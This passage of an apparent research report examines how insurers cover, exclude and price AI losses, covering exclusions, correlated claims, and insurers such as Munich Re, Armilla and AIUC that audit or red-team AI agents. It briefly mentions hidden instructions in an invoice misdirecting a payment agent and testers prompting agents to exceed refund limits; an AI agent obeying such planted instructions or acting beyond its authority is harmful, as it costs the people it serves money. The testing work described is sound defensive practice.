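Tank and car insurers had cheap information that predicted losses. Steel rusts in much the same way every year, so a tank's age remains a useful guide, but hackers look for ways around each new defence. Trout adds that a company that improves its security may divert attackers to a less secure one, in which case its insurer saves money but the total harm may not fall.

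Insurers rewarded safer tanks and safer drivers even though customers in both markets could choose a competitor. Competition seems to weaken prevention more when an inspection is slow, expensive or intrusive. Tank owners also had to buy cover once the state fund closed, and every insurer they approached was likely to ask about the age of their tanks. A company that disliked one cyber insurer's questions could choose another insurer or, in many cases, go without cover.

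Tank owners also had to report leaks, and boiler explosions are hard to hide. Cyber insurers had no such public record for most kinds of attack. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, many AI failures will also go unreported. Crashes involving self-driving cars are an exception, and insurers may be able to model them fairly well. But the public may never hear about an AI agent that sends money to the wrong account, and even the victim of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used AI to write the malicious software.

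Insurers can sometimes inspect without much data. Nuclear insurers had hardly any accidents to study, but they had a small number of customers who each paid a large premium, and no competitors to undercut them. They could therefore employ engineers to judge each plant directly. Most cyber insurers had neither good data nor enough premium per customer to pay for expert judgment instead.

Cyber insurers also have to worry about many customers suffering losses at once. An attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could harm companies in every industry, whereas a boiler explosion in Ohio doesn't damage boilers in Texas. Schwarcz and Wolff say this has made insurers cautious about how much risk they accept, and expect the same problem with AI because so many companies depend on a few models. Smaller policies bring in smaller premiums, which leaves less money for inspection.

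Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make companies report AI incidents, so that insurers and regulators can learn which safeguards work. In 2022, Congress passed a law to require reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff think this law could have come twenty years earlier if regulators had not expected insurers to collect the data.

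## Which AI losses do insurers cover today, and why are so many excluding them?

Most companies' insurance against AI losses still comes from policies that insurers wrote without AI in mind. The wording neither includes nor excludes these losses, so the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced, known as silent AI exposure. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard exclusions to remove much of this exposure from general liability policies. A few specialist insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses.

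### Older policies that never mention AI

Under an older policy, cover usually depends on the kind of harm. Employment practices insurance may cover a claim that an AI hiring tool discriminated against applicants, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). If an AI failure stops a logistics platform, cyber or property insurance may cover the lost income.

Some AI losses fit several policies or none. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or part of the background. For example, if fraudsters use a deepfake video of an executive to steal money from a company, an amendment to the company's cyber policy may cover the cost of responding, but reimbursement of the stolen money depends on the wording of its crime policy.

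In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Customers may be overconfident about their coverage. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing policies already covered generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content.

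### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use. That wording covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. ISO's new AI exclusions are optional, and insurers can also write their own, as W. R. Berkley did. The table is based on Verisk's description of the ISO forms, as reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), and on CSIS's account of Berkley's exclusion.

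| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, under separate cover for products and finished work |
| Berkley's exclusion | Any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it |

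ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". An airline's chatbot clearly fits, and the retailer's payment agent probably does. But the ISO exclusions would make little difference to a claim over a misdirected payment, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. The exclusions matter more if a chatbot defames someone or an AI-designed part injures a worker.

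The words "arising out of" could make these exclusions very broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for a single estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer might refuse the whole claim.

Berkley's exclusion goes further and is meant for policies that do cover financial losses, such as professional liability and directors' insurance. CSIS reads it as letting the insurer invoke the exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. Leung and colleagues judged that it removed coverage for 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. They judged that the ISO forms removed coverage for only three, but warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

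Courts have not yet decided how far any of this wording extends. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written by lawyers who represent policyholders, argues that a sweeping exclusion does not necessarily settle whether a loss is covered. Some insurers also narrow cover less visibly, for example by changing definitions or adding application questions, according to the law firm Fenwick. CSIS describes policies that still cover AI losses, but only up to a small fraction of the normal limit.

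### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers generally must file new policy wording with each state's regulator. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers that applied.

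*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, gives a much lower approval rate. It cites an analysis by Insuraviews, a company that tracks such filings, which found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings from January to late April and rejected less than 1%. The two approval rates are compatible if most of the other filings were still waiting for a decision. When regulators did object, it was often because the wording was too broad or failed to define generative AI.

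Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, published a later count. By 31 July 2026 it had found 4,078 exclusion records, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. These are state-level records, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably adds 40 to the total. But the count leaves out insurers that operate outside the state filing system, so it may understate how common the exclusions are.

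None of these figures measures how many customers have lost cover. "In force" means an insurer may use the form, and Big “I” describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. AIG, for example, has filed an exclusion but told regulators or the press that it has no current plans to use it. There seems to be no public count of policies with an AI exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do, but that she expected rapid adoption in most kinds of cover.

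The filings also represent fewer than 60 independent judgments about AI, because seven insurers made more than 60% of the generative AI filings that Insuraviews examined, and most of the wording followed ISO's. An insurer gives up little by filing early and can decide later whether to use the exclusion. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy has reached its limit, so insurers seem to be protecting themselves first against very large losses.

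An insurer has no reason to prevent a loss it excludes, since it will not have to pay for it. The exclusion also leaves the whole loss with the customer, which reduces moral hazard, at least among companies with enough assets to pay for the harm they cause. Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for customers who disclose their use of AI and allow audits. Those conditions would be closer to the requirements a title insurer sets before it issues a policy.

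### Cover that names AI

Companies that want certainty can buy limited amounts of affirmative AI cover. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, and the specialist Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Some of these insurers test or audit a customer's system before insuring it. Larger and older insurers have mostly added AI to existing products. CFC, for instance, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026.

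Small firms may have fewer choices. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-regulated insurer that would restore the coverage contractors lose through the exclusions. However, HSB, the boiler insurer, began offering AI liability coverage to small businesses in March 2026.

More than 90% of the companies in Jia and colleagues' survey wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution, which seems right because respondents didn't have to pay the higher premiums. Companies that had already suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance, which could be a sign of adverse selection, or they may have learned from experience.

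Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 threats, from false answers to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled disagreements by discussion. AI models helped them find and check sources.

| What public materials indicate | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
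|---|---|---|
| The product covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Cover is uncertain | 127 | 27.5% |
| The product excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

Leung and colleagues treat their 52.7% as an upper limit, and it does not mean that insurers cover about half of AI losses. They worked from public materials such as product pages, press releases and filings, did not examine signed contracts, and counted a threat as covered if an advertisement named it. The result also depends on what they chose to list, because more than half of the 26 items were products designed to cover AI. Each item counts equally, so a start-up's policy with a handful of customers has the same weight as an ISO exclusion that almost any American insurer could adopt.

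The method is better at showing what insurers choose to advertise. Nine products offered cover for copyright and similar claims and eight for false answers, but none covered employees' use of AI tools without permission. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the map with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents and found little relation between how often a problem occurred and how many products covered it. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which did not appear among the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Public reports may exaggerate that contrast, because fraud is more likely to make the news than a slow loss of accuracy.

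### Is generative AI insurable?

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurance needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
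| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | A serious fault could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | Moderate typical claims | Fines and widespread errors could be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the risk | Little data so far, though more should accumulate |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
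| Adequate premiums | Prices that cover costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Systems may produce harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

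Maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry scored as the most serious problems. Jia and colleagues call the scoring "inherently subjective" and offer it as a basis for discussion. CSIS's summary lists the same three problems in one place but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another.

Pre-deployment evaluation would help most with information asymmetry. CSIS considers this the most fundamental failure and argues that fixing it would make the others easier to fix. A mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data about it when deciding whether to offer cover. A test report would give them some of that data. Evaluation could also lower the average loss by checking, for instance, that a payment agent cannot transfer more than $10,000 without approval.

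CSIS concludes that insurers have no stable average loss to work from, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. It compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline, the $25 million stolen from Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The $110 million is only what the plaintiff asked for, and Arup's loss did not come from its own AI system. An insurer would also price these risks separately, just as it prices fire and theft separately.

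Leung and colleagues assess each threat separately against a shorter list of six criteria and reach a more favourable result, finding that false answers and declining accuracy meet all six. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they treat several insurers' price quotes as evidence that pricing is feasible. No insurer has published detailed claims results for the affirmative products they studied, and two of the main sellers had offered this kind of cover for less than two years. Still, a chatbot that misquotes refund rules seems much easier to insure than "generative AI" as a whole.

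Insurers also expect more lawsuits. The number of American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS takes from Testudo, which sells AI insurance. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) puts the cumulative total at just over 700, so the count must have started at about 65. Wolfe Research, which must use a broader definition, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025 alone, up 140% in a year. These figures do not show how many plaintiffs will win or how much of the cost will fall on insurers.

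### A thousand claims from one fault

Insurance works best when one customer's loss is unrelated to another's. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will typically fall within about $3 million of that (one standard deviation), and it will exceed $18 million in fewer than one year in a hundred.

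Now suppose that the losses are correlated because all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model and suffer losses only when it fails. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

Most real groups of customers would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of policies, *p* the chance of a claim on each, and *ρ* the correlation between any two customers' claims, from 0 for independent claims to 1 for claims that always occur together. If every claim is $1 million, the standard deviation of the total, in millions of dollars, is

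*√( np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )*

With 1,000 policies, a correlation of just 0.01 between claims raises the standard deviation of total claims from about $3 million to more than $10 million. Selling more policies then hardly helps. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 policies cuts the standard deviation from 31% of average claims to 16% if claims are independent, but only from 104% to 101% if their correlation is 0.01.

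Correlated losses make cover expensive because the insurer needs enough capital for the worst year. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting $1 billion at risk, that capital costs $80 million a year. Spread over 1,000 policies, that is $80,000 each, while expected claims are only $10,000 a policy. Few customers would pay that much. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that produced 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

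A shared failure could start with a security flaw, an update that makes a model worse at some task, or a government order to withdraw a model. The US government already used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Similar losses can occur within one company. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI inspection system that approves an entire run of defective products, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

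Evaluation can reduce only part of this risk. Suppose each customer's 1% chance of a claim consists of 0.8% from its own mistakes, such as giving an agent too much access, and 0.2% from a failure of the shared model. Evaluations that halve the customers' own mistakes would cut average claims from $10 million to $6 million a year, but the insurer would still face a $1 billion loss about once in 500 years. Testing the model itself might uncover a fault that the developer could fix. That would make a shared failure less likely, but the loss would be just as large if one happened. Testing also could not reveal a fault introduced by a later update.

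To reduce the losses from a shared failure, an evaluator would have to check what happens when the model goes wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 customers had a working approval step or a backup from another developer, the same failure would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion. The insurer can also limit how many customers it covers on any one model. For that, it needs to know which models they use, but it doesn't need to test anything. None of the products studied by Leung and colleagues publicly offered to cover losses that hit many policyholders at once.

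### The developers' own insurance

A company that builds a widely used model can face claims from all over the economy, and the largest developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance to cover them. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and American nuclear insurers provide more than that for a single site. CSIS estimates that the leading developers' exposure to lawsuits is roughly ten times the insurance available to them.

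They therefore pay the largest claims themselves. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. A copyright claim over training data resembles a title defect in that the developer has already copied the material before any new policy begins. An insurer could look for the problem in advance, but unlike an unreleased mortgage, it might have no affordable fix, and the insurer would probably exclude it.

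OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Apart from any reinsurance it buys, a captive pays claims with its owner's money, which gives it good reason to look for faults. But no outside insurer has money at stake unless a reinsurer takes part.

Developers also limit what they owe to business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although it promises to cover certain intellectual property claims. A company that pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and owes its own clients $2 million after a model's error could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. If the company's insurer has added a broad AI exclusion, the company must pay the other $1.94 million itself.

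## Which AI insurers test a system before they cover it?

A company whose ordinary insurance excludes AI losses can buy separate cover, and a few sellers examine the customer's system first. Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) come closest to title insurers, which search for defects and fix them before they issue a policy. Most public information about these products comes from the sellers, their customers or their investors.

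### Munich Re insures a model's accuracy

Munich Re, the reinsurer that owns HSB, has sold AI insurance since 2018 under the name aiSure. Its first policy covered a fraud-detection model. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. Staff first look at how the customer built and maintains the model, checking for problems such as training data that doesn't resemble the cases the model will handle. They then use records of its past performance to estimate how likely it is to do worse than promised. According to Emerj, an AI research firm, staff also check that the people who label the data do so consistently throughout the model's life.

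The premium depends on how well the model performs and how consistently. Suppose a developer guarantees that its model will miss no more than 3% of frauds in any month. A model that misses 2% every month is a better risk than one that averages 2% but sometimes misses 8%.

Munich Re can pay without a lawsuit or a finding of legal liability. The insurer Mosaic sells cover of up to €15 million in partnership with aiSure. The Royal Gazette reports that this cover pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance between the AI provider and its customer. Suppose a company guarantees that its invoice-screening tool will miss no more than 2% of forged invoices. In a year, the tool's users receive 1,000 forged invoices for $5,000 each, and the tool misses 35. The guarantee allows for 20, so a policy that covers only the excess would pay for 15, or $75,000. The users bear the other $100,000,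 much as they would under a deductible.

Companies that build models for their own use can also buy this cover. In an example from Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That condition seems harder to apply than an accuracy target, because valuers often disagree.

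Munich Re seems to charge for errors rather than require customers to remove them. According to Lucas in *AI makes mistakes?*, the company's AI specialist Michael von Gablenz told the Financial Times that it was "comfortable covering a broad range of error rates", which the premium would reflect. A title insurer would normally require a release of an old mortgage instead of charging more for the policy. Prices can still encourage prevention, as they did for gas stations in Michigan, but only if customers know how much a better model would save them.

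The cover could also reduce customers' own testing. Munich Re tells AI providers that a guarantee can shorten the trials, or "proofs of concept" (POCs), that customers run before buying, and asks "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" But these trials use the customer's own data and staff, so they may reveal problems that an assessment of the model would miss.

### A model that screens mortgage applicants

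MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees, sells AI screening of mortgage applicants to credit unions and community banks. One employee spends three hours a day reviewing borderline cases, and the model handles the rest. The service comes with insurance that pays if "excess errors" by the model lead to more defaults than it predicted. It does not pay for defaults caused by interest rates, a weak economy or new regulations.

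Armilla checked the model's performance, fairness and robustness, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance*, and helped obtain cover from reinsurers including Greenlight Re. Munich Re also lists MKIII among its aiSure customers.

An insurer may find it hard to separate the model's errors from the effects of the economy. Suppose the model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 loans and 36 occur. If defaults on similar loans elsewhere rose by half, the insurer could attribute 10 of the 16 extra defaults to the economy and only 6 to the model. A lender that compared the loans with a different group might attribute a different number to the model.

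MKIII's co-founder Bryan Adler said the main benefit for lenders was that they could hold less capital against the loans. Lucas reports that lenders using the service have together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. These rough figures suggest premiums of perhaps a tenth of the limit, far more than the 0.3% to 3% that Trout gives for technology errors and omissions insurance. Premiums that high could easily pay for a thorough evaluation, especially since every lender uses the same model. But a fault in that model could cost all of the lenders money at once.

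### Armilla sells evaluations as well as cover

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, is a coverholder at Lloyd's of London, so it can issue policies on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters. It sells a warranty and a liability policy. The warranty backs a developer's written promise that its system will meet agreed measures, such as accuracy, and pays the developer's customer if the system falls short. The liability policy, announced in April 2025, covers legal costs and damages when an AI system's errors harm others (Armilla, 2025).

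Evaluation is most clearly part of Armilla's warranty. The head of Private AI, whose software removes personal details from data, says Armilla's checks and warranty sped up sales to large companies. Another customer, Accend, needed an independent audit of its risk-assessment system to bid for a contract with a financial technology company, and hired Armilla to do it. In both cases, the demand for testing came from the AI system's buyers, much as demand for title insurance comes from mortgage lenders.

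For liability cover, Armilla uses test results in place of a long claims history. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters (2025) that tests of many systems had given the company data on how likely failures were in different uses and how much they might cost. But Armilla does not say that every liability applicant must have its own system evaluated, so it might set some prices from tests of similar systems.

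Armilla's policy can also be combined with a cyber policy from the insurer Chaucer. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* gives limits of $25 million or more for AI liability and $10 million for cyber losses. If a company's payment agent misreads an invoice and sends a client's money to the wrong account, Armilla's policy should cover the loss. If a hacker steals the agent's password and makes the same transfer, Chaucer's should. A loss caused by hidden instructions to the agent in an invoice could plausibly fall under either policy, and the two companies have agreed on rules for dividing losses. Splitting the coverage this way helps prevent losses because the policy for the AI system's own mistakes comes from a company that knows how to test for them.

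### AIUC's standard for AI agents

AIUC certifies AI agents under its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass. It launched the standard in 2025 and updates it every quarter. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC reproduced the requirements in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

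| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outside testers try to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools, such as a payment system, without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
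| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Certification combines an audit with adversarial testing. An outside auditor first checks the company's controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval to do this work, says the auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs. AIUC then sends the agent thousands of prompts meant to make it misbehave, reviews all the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate. The audit happens every year, and the testing happens at least every three months.

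AIUC gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorized refund. The auditor would look for limits on which tools the agent can use and how much it can pay out, and for records of what it did. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed those limits. The retailer in section 1 could prepare its payment agent for the same checks. But AIUC describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, so the retailer could presumably get a certificate without having an employee check large payments, if its other safeguards were good enough.

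A company also doesn't necessarily have to fix every fault before it gets a certificate. The standard suggests that companies make someone responsible for each fault and set a deadline based on its severity, so they can presumably leave minor faults until later. Title insurers make similar judgments when they insure a title despite an old mortgage, but they can also exclude an unfixed defect from the policy.

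Quarterly tests are more frequent than most insurers' inspections, but a developer could replace the underlying model the day after a test. AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring companies to run their own tests before major changes. AIUC also advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should reassess an agent after its model, instructions, tools or spending limits change. It argued that testing the model alone cannot show whether a company has set up its agent safely.

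AIUC says the price and availability of cover depend on the audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025). AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained how on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Underwriting Superintelligence*. He said insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a court case and can combine those estimates with the failure rates from tests.

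Suppose 2 of every 1,000 simulated attacks make an agent leak a customer's record. If the insurer expects 500 real attacks a year and a cost of $20,000 per leak, it should expect $20,000 of claims a year. A repair that halves the failure rate would cut that to $10,000. But the tests measure only the failure rate, so the insurer has to estimate the number and type of real attacks from other evidence.

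### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, the voice technology company ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first to have insurance for AI voice agents based on AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs does not say how many tests they failed, what it changed as a result, which insurers back the policy or how much it covers.

ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents, which businesses use for work like customer support and sales. Each business can give its agent different instructions, data and tools, so tests of the platform reveal only part of the risk. Businesses can seek certificates for their own agents, and ElevenLabs claims that its built-in safeguards take them up to 75% of the way to certification.

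One ElevenLabs customer got a certificate in four weeks for an AI agent that answers questions about property. During that time, ElevenLabs' engineers helped to strengthen the agent's defences. This is probably the closest public example to a title agent's curative work, although ElevenLabs doesn't say what the engineers fixed. As the supplier, ElevenLabs has a commercial interest in its customers' success, and the repairs did not have to wait for the insurer to pay for them.

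### Insurers that rely on other information

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that announced itself in October 2026, monitors AI agents while they work. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor first lists every agent a company runs and measures the risk of each. It then checks the agents' decisions against the company's rules, blocks any that break them, and measures an agent's risk again whenever its model, tools or data change. Harbor says it insures the risk that remains.

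If the retailer had a rule against unapproved payments above $10,000, Harbor's software could stop such a payment before the money left. The tracking devices that car insurers use record bad driving but can't intervene. Testing before launch is still useful, because it can find faults before they harm anyone, and monitoring can enforce only the rules that somebody has thought to write. Harbor co-founder Jesús Santos therefore goes too far when he says that, at the current pace of change, assessing an agent at a single point in time "seems useless".

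Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor as putting "its own money" behind the remaining risk. But Harbor started with $10 million of funding, so it could not pay many large claims without help from a bigger insurer.

Testudo, the AI insurer whose lawsuit counts CSIS used, covers up to $9.25 million per customer, according to the anonymous website AgentInsured. Testudo tracks litigation. Court records can help an insurer estimate how often companies get sued and over what, but they do not show whether a particular applicant's chatbot gives false answers. Other insurers now ask about AI policies and staff training. Their questions have the same weakness as cyber insurers' questionnaires, because a company can truthfully report that it has an AI policy even if nobody follows it.

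Small businesses are the least likely to get individual testing, because their premiums would probably pay for little more than a cheap automated test. HSB already sells them AI liability cover, and the insurer Cowbell followed in November 2026 with a policy for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Unlike many of HSB's boiler customers, chatbot owners generally don't need an inspection certificate to run their systems.

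The table compares the four companies that examine or monitor AI systems. A dash means that the company's public description gives no clear answer.

| | Munich Re (aiSure) | Armilla | AIUC | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | The model's development and past performance | The model's performance, fairness and robustness, at least for warranties | The agent and the controls around it | Every agent the company runs, and its decisions |
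| Who tests | Munich Re | Armilla | AIUC, with outside auditors for the controls | Harbor |
| Who pays for testing | – | The customer, if it orders an audit | Apparently the company seeking a certificate | – |
| Must faults be fixed before cover? | Apparently not, but more errors mean a higher premium | – | Required controls must be in place, but some repairs can apparently wait | – |
| Do results change the price? | Yes | Test data inform prices | Yes | – |
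| How often testing recurs | – | – | At least every three months, with a yearly audit | After each change to the model, tools or data |
| Limit of cover | €15 million through Mosaic | $25 million or more | $50 million | – |

### Who loses if a certificate is wrong?

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC has a reason to write requirements that companies can meet and to pass the companies that apply, because each certificate can lead to a policy sale.

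Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. He also notes that companies seeking an AIUC-1 certificate choose their own auditor and decide which agent to submit. An auditor that is too strict may lose the next job. Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC approved, says it works only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. That removes one conflict of interest, but Schellman still depends on those companies for repeat business. Companies can't look for an easier technical test, though, because AIUC runs that test itself.

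AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if agents they had certified caused claims. A rating agency did not have to repay investors when a bond it had rated highly defaulted, so an insurer that tests its own customers should have a better incentive to test them accurately. Baker and Swedloff made a similar argument when they compared insurers' safety advice to a bond, in the sense of a financial guarantee.

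The strength of that reply depends on who pays the claims. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told VentureBeat in 2025 that the policies would be "backed by the balance sheets of the big insurers". It is unclear whether AIUC also pays part of each claim. Suppose it earns $100,000 in fees and commission from a customer whose agent later causes a $5 million claim. If another insurer pays the whole claim, AIUC keeps its $100,000. If AIUC has to pay 10%, it pays $500,000, five times what it earned.

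Bad certificates would still hurt AIUC indirectly. The insurers behind it could demand stricter tests or refuse to back more policies, and without their backing it would have little to sell. But those consequences may arrive years after the sale. AIUC has raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*), and its investors may care more about how quickly it signs up customers.

Title insurers face the same problem with their agents, and some respond by making agents pay the first part of a claim or by reviewing claims for agents' mistakes. The insurers behind AIUC and Armilla could do both. Armilla, like AIUC, sells cover backed by other companies' capital, but Armilla names those companies. Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex back its liability policy, and Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re back its warranty.

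Munich Re has the clearest incentive to assess carefully, because it puts its own capital behind the models it examines. The division of roles is less clear when it works with partners. For cover sold through Mosaic, Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that Mosaic underwrites the risk while Munich Re's aiSure provides the technical expertise.

AIUC, which acknowledges its commercial interest, warns that relying on a few testing firms or methods could create "correlated false confidence". If a test missed the same fault in 1,000 companies' systems, the insurer could face 1,000 claims from customers it had considered safe. Paying claims would give the insurer a reason to improve the test, but only after the first losses revealed the gap.

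### Has testing reduced claims?

No AI insurer appears to have published evidence that its testing reduced claims. AIUC has instead given figures for test results. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that agents sometimes fail up to 25% of certain attacks in the first round of testing. After the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that checks answers against source documents, the failure rate often falls by 90%, which would take it from 25% to 2.5%.

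That would be a large improvement, and it suggests that companies can fix many of the faults AIUC finds. But Kvist was describing selected results from his own customers, and the podcast's host had invested in AIUC. The figures also do not show how many of those faults would have led to a claim.

Newer products have had little time to produce evidence. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025, and ElevenLabs announced its policy in February 2026. Munich Re has been insuring AI since 2018, so it probably has the most useful records. It could compare the error rates it predicted with the actual rates, and report whether customers improved their models after an assessment.

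## Can an evaluation find the faults that later cause claims?

Without claims data from AI insurers, statistics and recent research give the best idea of what a test can reveal. A title examiner has an easier job than an AI tester because a limited number of documents affect one house, they describe past events, and the examiner can read them all. The search can still miss forged signatures and concealed heirs.

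An AI system has no equivalent list of documents. The airline's chatbot might pass every test and then give a false answer to a customer who phrases a question oddly. The developer might replace the underlying model, the airline might connect the chatbot to its refund system, or an attacker might find a message that makes it reveal another passenger's booking. A tester can only try a sample of inputs and estimate how often the system will fail on the rest.

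### What 5,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a tester asks the airline's chatbot 5,000 questions and it answers all of them correctly. Let *p* be the true chance of a false answer and *n* the number of questions. If the questions are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can then work out how high the failure rate would have to be for a perfect score to happen only 5% of the time:

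*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

If a test of *n* questions finds no false answers, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of false answers is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. With 5,000 questions, the bound is 0.06%. The true rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out rates up to 0.06%, which would mean 600 false answers a year if customers ask a million questions.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible per million uses | Cost at 10 cents a test |
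|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | $50 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | $500 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 | $5,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $300,000 |

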